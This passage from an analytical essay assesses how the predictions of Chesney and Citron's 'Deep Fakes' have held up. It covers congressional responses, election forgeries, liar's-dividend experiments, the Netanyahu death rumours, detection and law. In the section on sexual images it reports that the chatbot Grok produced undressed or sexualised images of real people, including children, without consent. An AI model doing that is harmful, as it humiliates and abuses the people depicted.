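Two months after the date on the draft, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign interference in American elections. His order covered covert and deceptive actions by foreign governments and their agents, even if they involved no hacking, so it did much of what the draft had recommended. There is no sign that the draft influenced the order. The published version of *Deep Fakes* still makes the recommendation and does not mention the order.

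### From the draft to Congress

Chesney and Citron also wrote shorter versions for people who make or follow policy. In October 2018, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published their brief *Disinformation on Steroids*. The council's magazine, *Foreign Affairs*, published their article *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War* in its January/February 2019 issue. In the article, they discussed detection software and provenance records, which show where a file came from and how it was edited, and described the alibi service again.

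In February 2019, Chesney and Citron gave the keynote address at a University of Maryland symposium that was, according to *Deep Fakes*, "inspired by this article". They adapted one of the essay's scenarios to Baltimore, where protests and unrest had followed Freddie Gray's death in police custody in 2015. They asked the audience to imagine that someone had released a deepfake at the time in which the officers said they had been ordered to kill him.

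By then several members of Congress had taken up the subject. At the end of July 2018, days after the draft appeared on SSRN, Senator Mark Warner published a white paper on regulating technology companies in which he proposed making platforms liable for some deepfakes. His plan was narrower than Chesney and Citron's because a platform would be liable only if it let the same material return after a victim had won a judgment against the person who posted it. In September three members of the House, including Adam Schiff, asked the Director of National Intelligence to report on how foreign governments might use deepfakes. Many people were raising the same alarm, so the timing is not evidence that Warner or the House members drew on the draft.

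The draft has a slightly stronger link to Senator Ben Sasse. In December 2018 he introduced a bill to make it a crime to create or distribute a deepfake to assist other unlawful conduct. The draft of *Deep Fakes* thanks Klon Kitchen, a former national security adviser to Sasse, for his suggestions. Someone who had worked closely with the senator therefore knew the argument, but this doesn't show that the bill came from it. Chesney and Citron expected little from criminal law, partly because the police had often neglected online abuse. The bill expired without a vote.

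The clearest link to lawmakers is Citron's testimony on 13 June 2019 before the House Intelligence Committee, which Schiff now chaired, at a hearing on deepfakes and national security. She described how enemies of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, had put Ayyub's face into a pornographic video. She also presented the article's main legal proposal, asking Congress to make Section 230 immunity conditional on reasonable moderation.

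Congress did not adopt that proposal in the defence act for 2020, which became law in December 2019. The act required the Director of National Intelligence to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes and to tell Congress about attempts to use them in American elections. It also authorised up to $5 million in prizes for detection technology. The prizes resembled the essay's request for more detection research, although others had asked for that too. The sum was far short of the "vast increase" that Chesney and Citron had thought might be necessary.

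The essay also reached at least one state legislature. The Minnesota House of Representatives website has a copy whose biographical note lists Citron as a 2019 MacArthur Fellow. The MacArthur Foundation announced that award in September 2019, so the copy dates from at least nineteen months after the essay appeared. The copy does not mention a bill. Its presence on the site is evidence that somebody gave legislators the essay to read, but not that they acted on it.

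## Have later events and studies borne the essay out?

### Forgeries in elections and war

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterms, videos appeared on X that baselessly accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. One post drew more than 1.3 million views, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Researchers blamed Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation linked to military intelligence. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes a clip in which a supposed former student of Talarico's confesses to the camera. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist whom the essay quotes, thought AI had probably generated it.

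This is close to the essay's example of a forged clip that "reveals" a candidate's crimes on the eve of an election. The main difference is that the forgers faked a witness instead of the candidate, which made the clip harder to rebut because there was no real speech or public schedule to compare it with.

A similar video attacked Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. It was a fake newscast that used pictures of Haya Akbik, a former Brown intern, who said the claims it attributed to her were "completely made up". Farid called the video a "fairly low-tech fake". X took down the original posts and suspended the accounts behind them, but copies stayed online, some with hundreds of shares.

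The clearest harm, then, was to a former intern's reputation. Both reports appeared before election day, so we can't tell from them whether the videos lost either candidate any votes. The view counts don't help much either. Meduza cites a Bloomberg finding that Russian bots inflate the view counts on their own posts, which can reach 200,000 in an hour and then stop rising, with almost no likes. That finding comes up in connection with another Russian network, which was spreading deepfakes of Robert De Niro and Cher, so it may not apply to the Talarico post.

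Forgers have also tried to influence a war. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, somebody released a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky calling for surrender, but Ukraine kept fighting. The deepfake resembles the essay's example of a forged announcement by emergency officials, except that it shows a president. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) opens with this case.

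Sceptics think the technology matters much less than the essay suggests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 uses of AI that Wired had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For instance, one candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his voice to read out what he typed. For each deceptive case, they estimated that the same material would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

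In the best-known example, a robocall used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. An impersonator could have recorded the same message, and nobody knows whether it stopped anyone from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million, which fits the essay's expectation that American law would sometimes reach domestic forgers.

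Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that crude edits were far more common. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Another video used actors to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. The Talarico video followed much the same plan two years later with a generated accuser, which supports the sceptics.

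Their argument has two gaps. The 78 cases are ones that somebody noticed, so a forgery that fooled everyone would be missing. And the cost estimates cover only the forgeries that people actually made. They don't show that a few hundred dollars would buy a convincing recording of American officials plotting in private. (An actor can also talk to reporters afterwards.)

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that persuading large numbers of people is very hard by any method. The 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion, yet an analysis of 40 field experiments that they cite put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections at zero. Party loyalty settles most votes long before a forgery appears. This is good evidence against a general flood of AI propaganda deciding elections, but weaker evidence about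 a single accusation of a serious crime, which is not much like an ordinary advertisement.

A well-timed fake might therefore still matter, and one set of experiments gives this reply some support. Deepfakes lowered people's opinions of politicians even when viewers realised the videos were fake, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. Fact-checks reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the reputations, much as the essay had feared. However, the bad feeling had largely faded by the end of the week. Such a short-lived effect would be harmless months before an election, but it could make a difference on the last weekend of a close race.

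Nobody has shown that this has happened. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that there is too little data to declare either a disaster or a false alarm, and that seems right. The sceptics' evidence is also about elections, which only one of the essay's nine scenarios mentions. Forged footage of soldiers killing civilians could do harm by enraging a few thousand people in one city, even if it didn't change the average voter's mind.

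### Doubt about genuine recordings

Chesney and Citron also predicted that deepfakes would make people more willing to reject true evidence. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested part of this in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant watched a clip or read a transcript from a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. The false claim either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed the politician's opponents.

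When people had only read about the scandal, the lie raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations if he pleaded general uncertainty and by 0.21 if he blamed his opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists regard an effect of 0.2 as medium-sized. In the first experiment, the share of readers who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed to him.

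The lie mostly failed when people had seen the video. Two of the experiments used video, and three of their four comparisons showed no reliable gain in support. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The liar's dividend was therefore smallest when a politician called a genuine recording a deepfake, which is the case the term was coined to describe.

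Schiff and colleagues suggest greater awareness of deepfakes as one possible reason for the exception. The share of participants who had never heard of the technology fell from 22 per cent in the first experiment to 8 per cent in November 2022. That would fit the law review article's claim that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes. But greater awareness should have most helped the politician who pleaded uncertainty, and he still gained nothing. The mood after the November 2022 elections may be a better explanation.

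In their experiment comparing different excuses, claiming misinformation worked better than apologising, but they could conclude only that it worked at least as well as a simple denial. If a simple denial works about as well, the public's fear of fakes may do little to help liars.

All this evidence predates the current generation of video tools. Grohmann and colleagues ran a test with video in early 2024, using 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and were told of an allegation that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology from the politician or the politician's false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

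This large gap does not overturn the American result, because the comparison is different. Apologizing for drunkenness confirms it, and the study had no group in which the politician kept quiet, so much of the gap may come from the damage done by confessing. The study's own analysis supports this, since people's belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. Still, the lie did make people more suspicious of a real recording, even though they had no party loyalty to either politician.

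The clearest recent case of a genuine recording being called fake involves Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. Rumours of his death spread in March 2026, during the war between Iran and the American-Israeli alliance. He gave a televised briefing on 12 March, and people on social media claimed that one frame showed six fingers on his hand, a familiar flaw of early AI images. He had five, but the light on his palm looked odd in low-quality copies, as Nilsson-Julien explains in *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (2026). One post about the supposed extra finger got nearly five million views, according to Al-Monitor's *What's real anymore* (2026).

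Three days later Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Iran's Tasnim news agency, which the Revolutionary Guards run, said this video was fake too, citing an AI detector. Some viewers said his coffee should have spilled. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days, though that count presumably includes posts denying the claim.

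This fits the essay better than it fits the law review article. The people who benefited from the doubt were Netanyahu's enemies and an audience that preferred to think he was dead, much as the essay had predicted, rather than a liar trying to escape a scandal. An apparently AI-made video of an injured Netanyahu lying on rubble had appeared the day before his briefing and contributed to the doubt. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) adds that an Israeli-backed campaign had earlier used AI-made videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

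Such doubt can be dangerous. According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup.

The essay's larger prediction, a slow loss of public trust, is much harder to test. It has not failed, but nobody has measured it properly. Neither set of experiments found that false claims of fakery reduced trust in the media, but one claim in one survey is a poor model of something that might take years. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which people who saw a deepfake rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after learning that it was fake, but nobody checked whether the effect lasted. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reported that experts still worried in September 2026 that voters would begin to doubt what was real.

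### Sexual images of private people

The essay's most confident prediction about harm was that stalkers would use fake sex videos to torment ordinary people. By the end of 2025, eight years after FakeApp, making a sexual fake had become far easier than Chesney and Citron had reason to expect so soon. People could publicly ask Grok, the chatbot on X, to undress somebody in a photograph. The technology policy site Techdirt reports that Grok produced images of people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped, without their consent.

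Elon Musk, who owns X and Grok's developer xAI, at first joined in by having Grok put his face on a picture of a man in a bikini. After reports that children were among the victims, he said that anyone who misused the tool would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. A number of people are suing the company, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its users.

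The essay did not predict every aspect of this abuse. It concentrates on videos, whereas the Grok scandal involved still images, and it does not mention children as victims of fake pornography. It also treats platforms as places where other people's forgeries spread, but in this case the platform also offered the tool. That may matter legally, because Section 230 protects platforms only for what somebody else posts, and a company whose own software made the image has a weaker claim to that protection.

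Arrests and lawsuits show that the abuse is real, but they are a poor measure of how common it is, because many victims never find the images, or decide not to report them. For the same reason, these cases can't show whether the victims are still mainly women, as the essay predicted.

Even so, this prediction has held up better than the political ones. The sceptics don't dispute it. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly exclude non-consensual images from their argument and call them a real danger. The prediction has probably held up better because a sexual fake can do harm without persuading many people. A fake nude can humiliate a schoolgirl even if everyone in her class knows it is fake, whereas a political forgery has to change votes or start a riot to cause harm.

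A believable video creates a further problem, because the victim may be unable to disprove it. Schiff and colleagues mention disputes over whether alleged sex videos of a Malaysian deputy minister and João Doria, a Brazilian governor, are real. Most private people don't have the lawyers and press officers who help politicians in such disputes.

### Detection, law and alibis

Chesney and Citron doubted that software would soon expose deepfakes reliably, and the Netanyahu case illustrates why. The detector that Tasnim cited labelled a genuine video as AI-made. Grok gave contradictory answers, sometimes calling the café video a deepfake because of "static coffee levels". GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from the same footage.

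The verification expert Tal Hagin explained the false alarm to Nilsson-Julien. Many detectors look for statistically unusual features, so a person who holds his hand in an odd way can set one off. Schiff and colleagues had warned in 2024, in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, that detectors had proved unreliable. Specialists can still help, as Farid did with the Talarico and Brown videos, though he gave likelihoods rather than proof. An unreliable detector may even be worse than none, because it gives people who want to reject a real recording what looks like scientific support.

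The law has changed more than the essay expected, though mainly for sexual images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to give people a way to report intimate images shared without their consent, including deepfakes. Platforms must then remove the images and any copies within 48 hours, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance in Hays Post's *FTC: Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). The FTC wrote to a dozen websites in May 2026 to warn them to comply. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells victims how to complain if a platform misses the deadline.

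Chesney and Citron wanted a broader duty, enforced through victims' lawsuits. The act instead sets a fixed deadline that applies only to intimate images, and a federal agency enforces it. That is clearer for the platforms and much easier for a victim who can't afford a lawyer. It doesn't help Talarico, because a false accusation of assault is not an intimate image.

Political deepfakes remain much less regulated. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reported that by late October 2026 people had identified more than 200 AI-made commercials in the midterm campaign, and that no federal rule covered them. Most state laws only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). A disclosure rule may restrain a campaign that cares about its reputation. *Generative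 Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious or flattering to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment. Russian intelligence officers don't have these concerns and will not label their forgeries.

Bans have run into the constitutional difficulty that Chesney and Citron described in 2019. Minnesota recently prohibited "nudification" technology, and xAI has sued to block the law on free speech grounds. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks people should shun such apps and their users, but he also thinks the law is so broad that xAI has a good case.

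The essay predicted that companies would sell authentication trails as alibis. Netanyahu needed such an alibi in March 2026 and got one without a paid tracking service. The café posted its own pictures of his visit. Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in Netanyahu's video to earlier footage of the room, and the Northwestern researchers showed that a date on the till was from 2026, not 2024 as doubters claimed. A private person accused of a racist remark wouldn't attract as much attention as a prime minister and would have to look for witnesses herself. The case shows that some people can prove their whereabouts with evidence that others happened to collect, but one case isn't enough to tell whether tracking services will find customers.

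Provenance records are a less intrusive alternative because they track the file rather than the person. Simon and Altay note that such records exist for some content, and recommend using them with eyewitnesses and pictures from other angles. A record can help show that a video is genuine, but its absence proves little as long as many genuine videos have none.

Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in the George Washington Law Review article *Deepest Fakes*, accept something close to the essay's worst case but reach a much calmer conclusion. They ask what courts should do about forgeries that cost nothing to make and that no expert can tell from real recordings. They answer that courts have managed with unreliable evidence before. Witnesses can lie, and people could fake paintings and photographs long before computers, so lawyers learned to question where evidence came from and whether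 other evidence supported it. They argue that jurors can do the same with video, and even expect people to become better judges of evidence once they stop trusting recordings automatically.

This is persuasive about trials. It also corrects the essay's assumption that once software fails, people will have little choice but to record their whole lives. The authors also suggest that what works in court could work for society in general, which is more doubtful. A court can take months, make witnesses answer questions and punish those who lie. Texans had two weeks to make up their minds about Talarico, and nobody could cross-examine his accuser. The café's photographs would probably have satisfied a jury that Netanyahu was alive, but on 17 March, five days after his briefing, he was still holding up his hands for a camera to prove it.
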